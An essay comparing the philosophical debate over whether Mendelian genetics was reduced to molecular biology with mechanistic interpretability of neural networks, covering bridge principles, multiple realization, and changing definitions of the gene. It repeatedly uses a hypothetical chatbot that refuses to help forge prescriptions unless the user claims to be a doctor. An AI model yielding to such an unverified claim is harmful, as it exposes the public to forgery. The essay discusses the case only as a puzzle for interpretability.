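# Reductionism in biology and physics as a guide to interpreting neural networks

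## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Reduction means explaining or deriving one science's claims about a system from a lower-level science's claims about its parts. For example, a chemist can explain why salt dissolves by describing how water molecules pull on its sodium and chloride ions. Biologists and physicists have long disagreed about how far reduction can go, for instance whether facts about genes can explain a whole organism. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognizers, now have much the same disagreement.

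A network's behavior depends on a very large collection of numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. So its makers can look up every number and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. The practical question is whether people can understand a trained network component by component or need higher-level theories, as they do for a gas and perhaps for a cell.

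Bottom-up explanation identifies the parts of a system and traces how they interact. Most work in mechanistic interpretability is bottom-up. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues' 2021 description of the aim, which is to reverse-engineer a network's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

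Top-down explanation works through properties of the whole, or of large groups of parts, without first accounting for each part. Temperature is the standard case. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes it as one number computed from the speeds of N particles of mass m:

T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ · (1 ± 1/√N)

Here ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed, and Boltzmann's constant is set to one. With a hundred particles, this average fluctuates by about a tenth, too much to be very useful. A liter of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so the fluctuation falls below one part in a hundred billion and an engineer can ignore the individual molecules. Physicists call this coarse-graining, which means replacing many small-scale variables with fewer large-scale ones while keeping the behavior of interest.

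AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, likewise recommends starting with a network's higher-level characteristics. It argues that biologists and psychologists start this way, and that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. But the life sciences don't clearly support this position, because Kästner and Crook appeal to them for the other side in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They want AI researchers to copy the strategies life scientists use to discover how a complex system is organized, and they call the result mechanistic interpretability.

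Some of the largest research groups have meanwhile changed their priorities. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team turned toward safety work that could pay off within about 18 months, and toward descriptions at other levels of abstraction. Smith and seven co-authors (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind. These decisions about priorities do not show that the parts are unreadable, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they are far more readable than most of the field had believed.

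### Genes, proteins and cells

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A chromosome is one very long piece of DNA together with the proteins that pack it; most human cells hold 46 of them, half from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA from which the cell makes a working product, usually a protein. The cell first copies the gene into RNA, a related and shorter-lived molecule, in a step called transcription. Then a molecular machine moves along the RNA three letters at a time and adds one amino acid to a growing chain for each triplet. The chain folds into a protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, from digesting sugar to carrying oxygen.

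Alleles are different versions of the same gene. One allele of a hemoglobin gene differs from the common version by a single DNA letter, which changes one amino acid in the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In people who inherit two copies, the altered protein clumps together after releasing its oxygen and bends red blood cells into a sickle shape. This is a very good bottom-up explanation of sickle-cell disease, but it doesn't explain why the allele is common in parts of Africa. The allele is common there because people with one copy survive malaria more often than people with none, and biologists have to study populations and mosquitoes as well as hemoglobin to learn that.

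Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA. A liver cell differs from a nerve cell because different genes are active in it. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA near a gene and start, stop, increase or decrease its transcription. Other genes encode these proteins, so genes in effect control one another, and biologists draw the result as a network. According to *Emergence* (2025), most biologists held to a gene-centered reductionism for some sixty years after the discovery of DNA's structure, and in the past two decades some have shifted their attention from the units to the interactions between them.

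### Neurons, weights and features

An artificial network has layers of simple units. A neuron is a hidden unit, and its activation is a single number. In the simplest design, the neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations depend on the network's input.

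Training usually works by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on some examples and measures how wrong the output is. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. It moves all the weights a small step in the better direction and starts again. No one specifies what a particular neuron should stand for.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer takes this list as input and adds something to it. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. In "The cat slept because it was tired", a head might copy information about "cat" to the position of "it". Neurons work on one token position at a time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026)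 describes a neuron as adding one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream.

A neuron's effect on the output can be easier to recognize than what activates it. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), shows a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output toward "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

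A feature is a pattern or direction in a network's activity that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as a direction along which activity grows when the text is in French. A circuit is a set of connected neurons, attention heads or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, in which features for Texas became active as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin".

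Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, the activations of two neurons define a plane, which could represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives cos 120°, or −½. A later unit that discards negative values leaves only the reading for the concept that is present. If two concepts occur together, each reads as only ½, and if all three do, they cancel out completely. The scheme therefore causes little error as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

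The hypothesis offered an explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, such as a famous one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who worked on the early evidence, now thinks the field misread it. The hypothesis also created a need for tools to separate the overlapping concepts.

The best known of these is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to approximate a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where x is the activity, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the f's are zero. For a sentence about fog over the Golden Gate Bridge, the few nonzero f's might belong to features that researchers have labeled "bridge", "San Francisco" and "fog". The labels are researchers' interpretations of the texts on which each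 feature is active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

### Three senses of reduction

People who argue about reduction are often arguing about different claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* distinguishes three kinds of reduction. Ontological reduction is the claim that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions, which hardly any biologist or philosopher now denies. Methodological reduction is the advice to study a system at the lowest possible level and look for molecular causes. Epistemic reduction is the claim that what scientists know about the higher level follows from what they know about the lower one, either because they can derive the higher-level theory from the lower-level one or because lower-level facts explain the higher-level ones.

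Someone can accept the ontological claim without accepting the other two, as neural networks show clearly. A network consists only of its weights and the fixed arithmetic that combines them with an input. Suppose a safety tester wants to know whether a chatbot will help people forge prescriptions. Everything about the chatbot that bears on the answer is in the weight file, but she would learn more from a few hundred well-chosen prompts than from reading the file. If she finds that the model refuses unless the user claims to be a doctor, she has learned something true, but there may be no way to derive that rule from the weights in steps a person could follow.

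Raw activations are no easier to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them opaque to humans and train a language model to translate them into text.

The AI Frontiers commentary goes further and doubts that a short explanation exists. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. The commentary argues that if a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. This is a persuasive argument against a compact account of everything a model does, but a weaker one against short explanations of single behaviors. A paragraph can explain how a library's catalog works without listing the books, and much of what fills the terabytes may similarly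 be content that an explanation can leave out. The commentary's better point is that a short account omits rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Epistemic reduction is hard to complete even in physics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that scientists still debate whether the laws of heat follow from the mechanics of particles, because the derivation relies on parameters taken from experiment. Biology adds the difficulty of multiple realization, where physically different mechanisms carry out the same higher-level process in different cases. Biologists also use "reduction" in several senses, so people can legitimately say both that it has succeeded and that it has failed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anyone who cites molecular biology as a success or failure of reductionism therefore has to say which of the three claims they mean.

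### Weak and strong emergence

"Emergence" is the usual word for what appears in a whole but not in its parts, and it too covers very different claims. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle.

His example of the weak kind comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. The rules contain nothing about movement, but a five-cell pattern called the glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Few people would foresee this from the rules, but anyone can deduce it by applying them on squared paper.

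Strong emergence would be a much bigger discovery. It would mean that the parts and their laws do not determine what the whole is like, so further laws are needed to connect the two. Chalmers thinks conscious experience is the only clear case. He counts the behavior of neural networks among the things that follow from low-level properties, "perhaps with great difficulty". That seems right, because a model's output, or the probabilities from which the program draws it, can be calculated from the weights and the input. So only weak emergence is in dispute for the behavior of networks.

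Weak emergence can still be a problem for interpretability. *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem* summarizes a stricter version from the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which the state of the whole can be predicted from the parts, but only by simulating every intermediate step. *The limited upside of interpretability* applies this worry to advanced AI. If an AI agent and its surroundings form a system of this kind, the quickest way to learn what the agent will do is to run it. Studying its fine-grained internals will not yield robust predictions, though coarse-grained models might.

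This is an argument from plausibility, and nobody has shown that any particular network is like that. Even if one were, there could still be shortcuts for particular questions. The Game of Life has no general shortcut, but we can predict that a glider with a clear path will move a hundred squares in four hundred steps without simulating them.

Papers on language models often use "emergent" in another way, for an ability that appears suddenly as models get bigger. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. They do not think such a jump is enough to call an ability emergent. They ask for a coarser description of the network's insides that predicts what the network does without needing the individual weights and activations. A top-down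 science of networks is possible only if such descriptions exist, and only research on actual networks can establish whether they do.

### What a precedent can show

A precedent from biology or physics can show that a research strategy worked or failed under identifiable conditions, but not that it must do so again. The precedent's value for neural networks depends on how many of those conditions also hold for them.

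Krakauer and colleagues note that physicists mostly coarse-grain systems with huge numbers of identical or nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, whereas learning and evolution adjust each part individually. Swapping two oxygen molecules in a gas changes nothing, but swapping two weights in a network usually changes its output. The averaging that gives a gas its temperature may therefore have no counterpart in a network, although Krakauer and colleagues allow that learned systems can have coarse-grained properties too.

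A neural network is more like a cell than a gas in this respect, since evolution has shaped a cell's genes one by one. Networks are easier to measure and experiment on than cells or gases, because a researcher can copy a network exactly, record every activation and rerun the same input as often as she likes. If a bottom-up program in biology failed because it lacked measurements, its failure is therefore weak evidence that a similar program would fail for networks.

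Reductionist successes do not always carry over to other problems, even within one science. Geneticists could trace sickle-cell disease to a single letter of DNA because changing that letter has an overwhelming effect. When they looked for the inherited causes of differences in height, they found thousands of variants, nearly all with tiny effects, and no single gene that explains why one person is taller than another.

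## Philosophical analysis of whether Mendelian genetics was reduced to molecular biology

Tracing sickle-cell disease to one DNA letter reduces a single disease to chemistry. Philosophers of biology have argued for half a century about a broader claim, that molecular biology reduced the whole of classical genetics, the earlier science of heredity. Classical genetics began with Gregor Mendel's crosses of pea plants. In the early twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students, working mostly on fruit flies, showed that genes lie along chromosomes, though they did not know what genes were made of. Morgan said in his Nobel lecture, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, that for genetic experiments "it does not make the slightest difference" whether genes are material particles. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

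By 1990 philosophers were treating genetics as a model case of failed reduction and applying it to other fields, as Waters pointed out in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*. They drew different conclusions about psychology. Patricia Churchland expected neuroscience to eliminate today's psychology, much as molecular biology had supposedly eliminated the classical gene. Patricia Kitcher took the same case as a sign that psychology would remain independent.

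### Nagel's model and Hull's objection

Ernest Nagel set the terms of the debate in 1961. He treated a theory as a set of statements that includes laws, and held that a lower-level theory reduces a higher-level one if the higher-level laws follow logically from it (the derivability requirement). Higher-level laws usually contain words that the lower-level theory lacks, so Nagel also required statements that connect the two vocabularies (the connectability requirement). Philosophers call these statements bridge principles.

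His model fits the physics of gases fairly well. For N particles bouncing around a box of volume V at pressure p, mechanics gives pV = N · ⅓m⟨v²⟩. The gas law, with Boltzmann's constant again set to one, is pV = NT. Mechanics has no term for temperature, but with the bridge principle T = ⅓m⟨v²⟩, the gas law follows in one step.

Old theories usually turn out to be somewhat wrong, and nobody can validly deduce a false law from true premises. Kenneth Schaffner therefore revised the deductive model of reduction in the late 1960s so that the lower-level theory only has to yield a corrected version of the higher-level one. He argued that biologists were already reducing classical genetics in this sense and could in principle complete the reduction.

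David Hull objected in 1974 that the bridge principles were unavailable because Mendelian and molecular terms are related many-to-many. Several different molecular mechanisms can produce the same Mendelian trait, such as a coat color, and the same mechanism can have different effects depending on the rest of the cell. Dupré makes the same point in arguing against the idea of deriving biology from physics. Hull and Michael Ruse also asked how much a theory can be corrected before it becomes a different theory. Schaffner wanted the corrected version to be "strongly analogous" to the original, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he did not specify how similar that is. Hull was objecting to this model of reduction, and he allowed that molecular biology might have reduced genetics in some other sense.

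### Mendel's second law in numbers

When philosophers ask whether Mendel's laws can be derived from molecular biology, they usually consider the second law, which holds that a parent passes on its alleles of different genes independently. In an example from Sterelny and Griffiths's *Sex and Death* (1999), knowing that a pea plant's egg or pollen carries the allele for wrinkled seeds doesn't help us predict whether it also carries the allele for yellow seeds.

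Suppose one gene has alleles A and a, and another has alleles B and b. A parent with one copy of each allele, written AaBb, makes eggs or sperm that carry one allele of each gene. By Mendel's law, each of the four possible combinations should make up a quarter of the total.

Whether two genes are inherited independently depends on where they lie. In meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, matching chromosomes pair up, may exchange corresponding stretches, and then separate, so that each egg or sperm gets one member of every pair. If the genes are on different pairs, they separate independently, like two coin tosses. Suppose versions A and B of the two genes lie near each other on one chromosome, and versions a and b lie on its partner. If exchanges never separated the two genes, half the eggs or sperm would carry AB and half ab. If exchanges break up the original combinations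 in 10% of eggs or sperm, 5% carry Ab and 5% carry aB.

| Combination | Genes on different chromosomes | Genes linked, 10% recombination |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 25% | 45% |
| ab | 25% | 45% |
| Ab | 25% | 5% |
| aB | 25% | 5% |

If r is the share of eggs or sperm with a new combination, each original combination has frequency (1 − r)/2 and each new one r/2. Mendel's law is the special case where r is one half.

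### Kitcher on laws and bridge principles

The best-known attack on the reductionist position is Kitcher's *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences* (1984). He argued that a reductionist has to accept three theses, all of which he thought false: that classical genetics contains general laws to derive, that bridge principles can connect its vocabulary to that of molecular biology, and that deriving the laws would explain why they hold.

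A follower of Schaffner would replace Mendel's second law with a corrected one that covers only genes on different chromosomes. Even the corrected law has exceptions, but Kitcher's objection is that geneticists have no use for it. Once they know that genes lie on chromosomes, they can work out any case by following the chromosomes, including the 45/45/5/5 case, which the corrected law does not cover. Such cases were common, since much of classical genetics consisted of working out where genes lie on the same chromosome. Students of the subject learn to solve problems by guessing which alleles are involved, computing the expected offspring and comparing them with the actual ones, rather than by deducing theorems from a few laws.

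A reductionist could reply that the formula with r is a law that covers both columns of the table. But r has to be measured for each pair of genes, and the formula assumes that both chromosomes of a pair are equally likely to be passed on. Kitcher mentions an exception in house mice, an allele that appears in 95% of the sperm of males with one copy of it. So he seems right that classical genetics is mostly a method. That is a problem for Nagel's picture of theories as lists of laws, but molecular biology might still explain why the method works.

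Kitcher considers a bridge principle of the form "x is a gene if and only if x is M", where M is a molecular description. M cannot simply specify a length, because some stretches of DNA of any given length are not genes. It also cannot be "whatever lies between a start signal and a stop signal for transcription", because geneticists count some regulatory stretches as genes even though the cell never transcribes them. Biologists still disagree about what to count as a gene. A reductionist could instead list the molecular structure of every gene that has ever existed. Kitcher replies that this list would not give a law, because a law must also hold for genes that might have arisen but did not.

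Kitcher also considers a weaker connection. Every gene is made of DNA or RNA, so perhaps Mendel's law follows from some law about how all stretches of DNA and RNA reach the eggs and sperm. He treats this as hopeless, but it looks more promising than that. Two stretches of DNA on different chromosomes normally assort independently whether or not either is a gene, and geneticists rely on this when they use DNA markers that are not genes to trace a disease through a family. But "chromosome" is a term from cytology, the study of cells and their visible structures, so the derivation would still not be purely molecular.

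### The gory-details objection

Kitcher's third argument is the most influential, and it would hold even if someone found the laws and the bridge principles. Genes on different chromosomes assort independently because chromosomes line up in pairs and each pair separates independently of the others. Adding the movements of individual molecules would obscure this explanation with what Kitcher calls "gory details".

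Meiosis belongs to a wider class that he calls pair-separation processes, in which some force pulls paired things apart and one of each pair goes to each descendant. Splitting two pairs of socks between two drawers by tossing a coin for each pair gives the same 25% figures. The force could be electrical, nuclear or gravitational. Cytology can describe the class as one kind of process, but in molecular terms it is many different kinds. So even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would miss the fact that any process of this kind gives the same result if it worked only with molecules.

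This is an argument from multiple realization, which Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had developed for psychology. Fodor considered a higher-level law of the form "all S are T". If S can be realized as M₁ or M₂ or M₃, and T as N₁ or N₂ or N₃, the lower-level counterpart is

(M₁ or M₂ or M₃) → (N₁ or N₂ or N₃)

which looks like several facts stuck together rather than a law. A law about money, for example, covers coins, banknotes and bank records, and no physicist would have a reason to group these.

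Putnam gave the example of a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The shapes and sizes explain this, and Putnam thought that a description of every molecule in the peg and the board would not, or would explain it terribly. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, disagrees. He thinks the molecular description does explain why the peg fits, though in more detail than we wanted, whereas saying that the peg fits because it is green gets the cause wrong. Similarly, he argues that although different cigarettes might contain different carcinogens, finding out which molecules do the damage would still help explain why smokers get cancer.

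Alex Rosenberg reached a similar verdict to Kitcher's in 1985, by a different argument. Many genes contribute to the red pigment in a fruit fly's eye, through branching and partly redundant pathways, and many of them have other effects too. A molecular description of "the gene for red eyes" would therefore be too intricate for anyone to use. Rosenberg attributed this to the limits of human minds and held that the molecular explanation would, in principle, be the best one.

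### What the critics of the consensus answered

Waters replied to Rosenberg that classical geneticists had never thought the relation between genes and traits was simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*, which Waters wrote, quotes Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant on the example of eye color in flies. Sturtevant explained that a single gene makes the difference between a red-eyed fly and a white-eyed one, but at least five genes, and probably many more, have to work together to produce red, so no one of them is the gene for red.

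Classical geneticists could predict which of a fly's offspring would have white eyes without knowing how the fly makes its pigment. They relied on what Waters calls the difference principle: a difference in a gene causes a uniform difference in a trait, given a particular genetic background and environment. Molecular biologists have routinely identified these gene differences as differences in DNA sequence. A DNA difference between two flies is much easier to find than a molecular definition of "gene for red eyes". This answers Rosenberg's objection well, but it does not support Nagel's model, since nobody derives a law this way.

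Against Kitcher, Waters points out that the molecular machinery that pairs and separates chromosomes is remarkably uniform from yeast to humans. No known organism separates its chromosomes by gravity or nuclear forces. Early critics of multiple realization in psychology made the same kind of argument. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, they suggested that if all examples of memory are similar, those examples may share a physical property.

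The uniformity of meiosis removes Kitcher's factual support, but part of his argument still holds. The 25% figures would be the same if chromosomes were built differently, so an explanation of the figures can leave out the chromosomes' chemistry, just as the explanation of the peg can leave out the kind of wood. This is true even if chromosomes separate in only one way, because it concerns only which details are relevant to one question.

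Genetic dominance is a better case of multiple realization. An allele is dominant if one copy gives the same trait as two. The allele for round peas is dominant because one working copy of a gene for a starch-making enzyme is enough. The allele for Huntington's disease is dominant because its protein does harm even when the other copy of the gene is normal. Classical geneticists can treat both alike when they predict offspring. Schaffner offered a molecular definition of dominance, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reductionism objects that his definition describes how one particular allele dominates another, not what all cases of dominance have in common.

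Waters thinks it would be perverse to prefer the classical account of dominance because it unifies more, since that would rank a shallow explanation above a deeper one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober holds that higher-level explanations can be more general and lower-level ones deeper, and that which is better depends on what one wants. A breeder predicting how many peas will be round needs only the classical account, while a doctor looking for a treatment for Huntington's needs to know that there is a harmful protein to remove.

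Huntington's is also evidence that molecular detail can improve a classical explanation. Baetu, in *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*, notes that about 5% of people with the Huntington's allele never develop the disease, and that the rest have it to varying degrees. Classical geneticists could only label this variation. Molecular analysis showed that the gene contains a repeated three-letter sequence, with fewer than 27 repeats in the normal version and 36 or more in the disease version, and that the number of repeats is related to how fast nerve cells decay. What had looked like one allele with unpredictable effects was a series of alleles. The corrected explanation was still of the classical type, about who inherits what, and Baetu stresses that the correction did not require restating terms such as "recombination" in the language of chemistry.

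### Rosenberg's change of mind

Kitcher agreed that molecular biology had done a great deal for genetics. Classical geneticists had to assume that genes copy themselves, although chemists knew of no complicated molecule that could, and the double helix showed how it was possible. Molecular biology also gave a precise account of what a mutation is. For sickle-cell disease, biologists could even derive the trait from the gene, but Kitcher considered this case unusual because red blood cells are practically sacks of hemoglobin. A biochemist can therefore compare two kinds of hemoglobin and take the development of the body for granted.

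In Kitcher's example, a mutation changes the shape of cells in the bud that will become a limb. Cells that normally touch are now too far apart, so a signaling molecule does not reach some of them, certain genes stay off, and the limb grows abnormally. The gap between cells explains what the genes do, so the explanation runs from the tissue down to the molecules.

By 1997 Rosenberg had come to reject this conclusion, and in *Reductionism Redux* (Rosenberg 1997) he pointed to what biologists had learned about fruit fly embryos. RNA from the mother collects at one end of the egg, and the protein made from it spreads toward the other end, becoming more dilute. The protein switches one gene on at high concentrations and off at low concentrations, which starts a cascade that divides the embryo into segments. The biologist Lewis Wolpert had asked whether a complete description of the fertilized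 egg's molecules would let someone compute the embryo, and Rosenberg thought it might well. In response to explanations that run downward, he argued that a gap between cells is itself an arrangement of molecules and has no causal powers beyond theirs.

By 2006 Rosenberg was also arguing that better information storage and processing might greatly extend people's ability to understand molecular processes. This fits his earlier objection, which was that human minds are too limited. It does not answer Kitcher, who had said that the molecular account would leave something out even for a being without such limits. It also does not resolve cases such as one the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes from the development of the large arteries near the heart. Gene activity changes the shape of an artery, the new shape changes the blood flow, and the flow then changes gene activity. Everything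 in the sequence consists of molecules, but a biologist who left out blood flow would have trouble explaining why gene activity changed.

Much of the disagreement over whether Mendelian genetics was reduced to molecular biology is about what an explanation is. Rosenberg (2001) makes this point in *Reductionism in a Historical Science* and adds that nobody can settle the dispute without a shared view of explanation.

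### Retooling

Waters thinks both sides were wrong to focus on comparing theories, because molecular biology mostly changed how geneticists work. In his account, geneticists find or make mutants that differ in some process of interest, analyze the mutants genetically, and recombine them to learn more. Morgan did this with crosses. Later geneticists kept the strategy and the crosses, and added DNA sequencing and techniques that silence chosen genes. Waters calls this retooling, and on his view it changed classical genetics without replacing it.

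*Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?* uses Mendel's wrinkled peas as an illustration. Mendel found the variants and crossed them, and in 1990 molecular biologists identified the mutation, a piece of extra DNA inserted in a gene. The paper also follows the search for the white-eye gene in fruit flies. Morgan's group tied the trait to a region of the X chromosome, and in the 1980s molecular biologists used that rough position to find the gene's DNA. They then put a working copy into flies with defective ones, and those flies could make the pigment again.

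According to *Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?*, retooling can itself end in a kind of reduction. Geneticists used to need a gene's classical position, a band on the chromosome, to know where to look for the gene. Molecular markers, which are recognizable DNA sequences at known places, let them find it without that position. The classical concept became dispensable in practice, although nobody had derived it from anything. Baetu worries instead that Waters makes molecular biology sound like a set of techniques with no knowledge of its own. The Huntington's case supports him, because the finding about repeats changed the explanation as well as the method. Still, retooling describes what happened in genetics better than Nagel's model does.

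### The same premises applied to neural networks

Take the chatbot that refuses to help forge prescriptions unless the user claims to be a doctor. To reduce this behavior in Nagel's sense, a researcher would need a bridge principle such as

a network makes the doctor exception ⟺ its weights satisfy M

where M mentions only weights and arithmetic. In a trivial sense M exists. It could be the statement that the arithmetic, run on every possible conversation, gives these refusals and these exceptions. But that only restates the behavior, and it is about as useful as a list of all the genes there have ever been. A useful M would be something that researchers could check without running the conversations.

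Multiple realization is easy to find in networks. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all the weights into and out of them, leaves the output unchanged. Ten neurons can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so even a tiny layer has millions of sets of weights that behave identically. If the neurons replace negative totals with zero, one can also double all the weights into a neuron and halve all the weights out of it without changing the output.

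These variants don't threaten a bridge principle, because the short phrase "the same apart from reordering and rescaling" covers them all. Networks that produced the same behavior by different computations would be a more serious problem, just as dominance arises by different mechanisms in round peas and Huntington's disease. Small networks can solve the same task with different algorithms, so M may have to be a list, and no one would know when the list was complete.

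How much this matters depends on whether the question is about one network or a whole class. The philosopher Marcel Weber argues that biologists can explain how one species of bacteria swims toward food even if other species do it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that biologists usually want to explain what many organisms have in common. But explaining a single case is more useful for networks than for flies, because no two flies are quite alike, while a company can serve millions of people with exact copies of one weight file. An explanation of the doctor exception in that file holds for every copy, though it may fail for the next model the company trains.

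Laws about neural networks are as scarce as laws in genetics. Researchers know many regularities in what particular models do, but hardly any exceptionless laws about the outputs of all language models that one could try to derive from their weights. The case of genetics suggests that this is a reason to give up Nagel's model of reduction for networks, but not to stop trying to explain them.

Neural networks are an odd test of Rosenberg's hopes for computing because they already meet a condition that embryos do not yet meet: anyone with the weights can compute what the network will do. Rosenberg saw that computability alone would be trivial, and he also asked that the computation break down into simpler steps and be relatively simple itself. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether large networks meet those two conditions, and faster computers do not settle the disagreement.

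The difference principle applies to neural networks with little change. If switching off one neuron stops the refusals, that neuron makes a difference in that network on those prompts. This doesn't make it "the refusal neuron", because many other neurons may be needed to produce a refusal, just as Sturtevant noted that many genes are needed to produce red eyes.

Failure to find a bridge principle need not block useful mechanistic work. Molecular biologists explained the copying of DNA, sickle-cell disease and the variability of Huntington's disease without ever producing the definition of a gene that Kitcher asked for. The failure would block claims about every network that behaves in a certain way, such as the claim that a test of weights catches all models that will help with forgery. A regulator who wants to certify that one model is safe needs only a one-way statement, that a model whose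 weights satisfy condition M will never help with forgery, and Nagel himself allowed bridge principles to run in one direction. Such a condition could be useful even if most safe models did not satisfy it. It may be very hard to find for a large language model, but not because of multiple realization, since M has to describe only one way of being safe.

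## The changing units of genetics and of interpretability

Geneticists never agreed on a molecular definition of a gene. *Genes* (Kitcher, 1982) begins with Elof Carlson's 1966 list of sixteen things biologists had taken a gene to be, including a point on a map, a sac of smaller particles and a segment of nucleic acid. Geneticists made some of their greatest discoveries while the definition was changing. Interpretability researchers have also changed their basic unit, from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, and in late 2026 several of them argued for returning to neurons. Whether these changes are a problem for interpretability depends on why similar changes did so little harm in genetics.

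### How each definition of the gene broke

Mendel's early followers used "factor" for whatever made two eggs or sperm differ in the traits they passed on. In 1909 Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" for the idea that "something" in the egg or sperm helps determine a property of the organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he wanted the word to imply no theory of what that something was. This was useful because Morgan's group could work out the order of genes on a chromosome without settling what a gene was.

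Geneticists of Morgan's time often pictured genes as beads on a string. Each bead had its own effects, a mutation changed a whole bead, and chromosomes broke only between beads when they exchanged pieces. In this picture, the gene was the unit of function, mutation and recombination.

George Beadle and Edward Tatum gave the unit of function a chemical meaning in the 1940s. They looked for mutants of a bread mold that could grow only with an extra nutrient, such as a vitamin. Each mutant seemed to lack one enzyme, a protein that speeds up one step in making the nutrient. This suggested that each gene is responsible for one enzyme. Biologists later amended this to one gene for each polypeptide, or chain of amino acids. Hemoglobin, for example, is not an enzyme, and it contains two kinds of chain that come from two different genes.

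In the 1950s Seymour Benzer showed that the gene could be divided, using viruses that infect bacteria. He infected the same bacterium with two mutant viruses, neither of which could multiply there alone. If both multiplied, he concluded that each supplied what the other lacked and that their mutations lay in different units of function, which he called cistrons. But even two mutants with damage in the same cistron sometimes exchanged DNA between the damaged places and produced a normal virus, so recombination could split a unit of function. Benzer proposed "recon" for the smallest piece that recombination can separate and "muton" for the smallest piece that a mutation can change. His results suggested that a muton could be a single DNA letter, in which case a cistron of a thousand letters would contain about a thousand places for a mutation.

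Biologists still thought of the cistron as one continuous piece of DNA until the 1970s, when they found that many genes are split. In plants and animals, the cell usually cuts pieces called introns out of the RNA copy and joins the remaining pieces, the exons, before it makes a protein. It can join a gene's exons in different ways to make different proteins, a process called alternative splicing. Sometimes it joins exons from separate RNA copies, even from different chromosomes, and it can also change individual letters of the RNA. These findings contradicted the rule of one gene for each polypeptide.

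Other genes produce no protein. Their final products are RNA molecules, some of which carry amino acids to a growing protein and many of which regulate other genes. The ENCODE project, which began in 2003 to list every functional element in human DNA, suggested that such exceptions were typical. Its researchers found that transcripts often overlap, that a single product can come from widely separated pieces of DNA, and that cells transcribe most of the genome. In 2007 Gerstein and colleagues, who were associated with the project, proposed defining a gene as the union of all the DNA sequences that code for "a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". Under this definition, a biologist identifies a gene by working back from its products to the DNA that codes for them, and excludes regions that only regulate.

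### Counting genes on one stretch of DNA

A hypothetical stretch of 1,000 DNA letters, which a cell always copies into RNA as a whole, contains four exons: A (letters 1 to 150), B (301 to 390), C (501 to 620) and D (851 to 1,000). Liver cells join A, B and D and make protein P from these 390 letters. Nerve cells join A, C and D and make protein Q from 420 letters. The intron between C and D also contains a short sequence from which cells make a working RNA molecule, R.

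| What counts as one gene | Number of genes | Which genes |
|---|---|---|
| A stretch that the cell transcribes as a unit | 1 | All 1,000 letters |
| The DNA for one protein | 2 | One for P and one for Q, which overlap |
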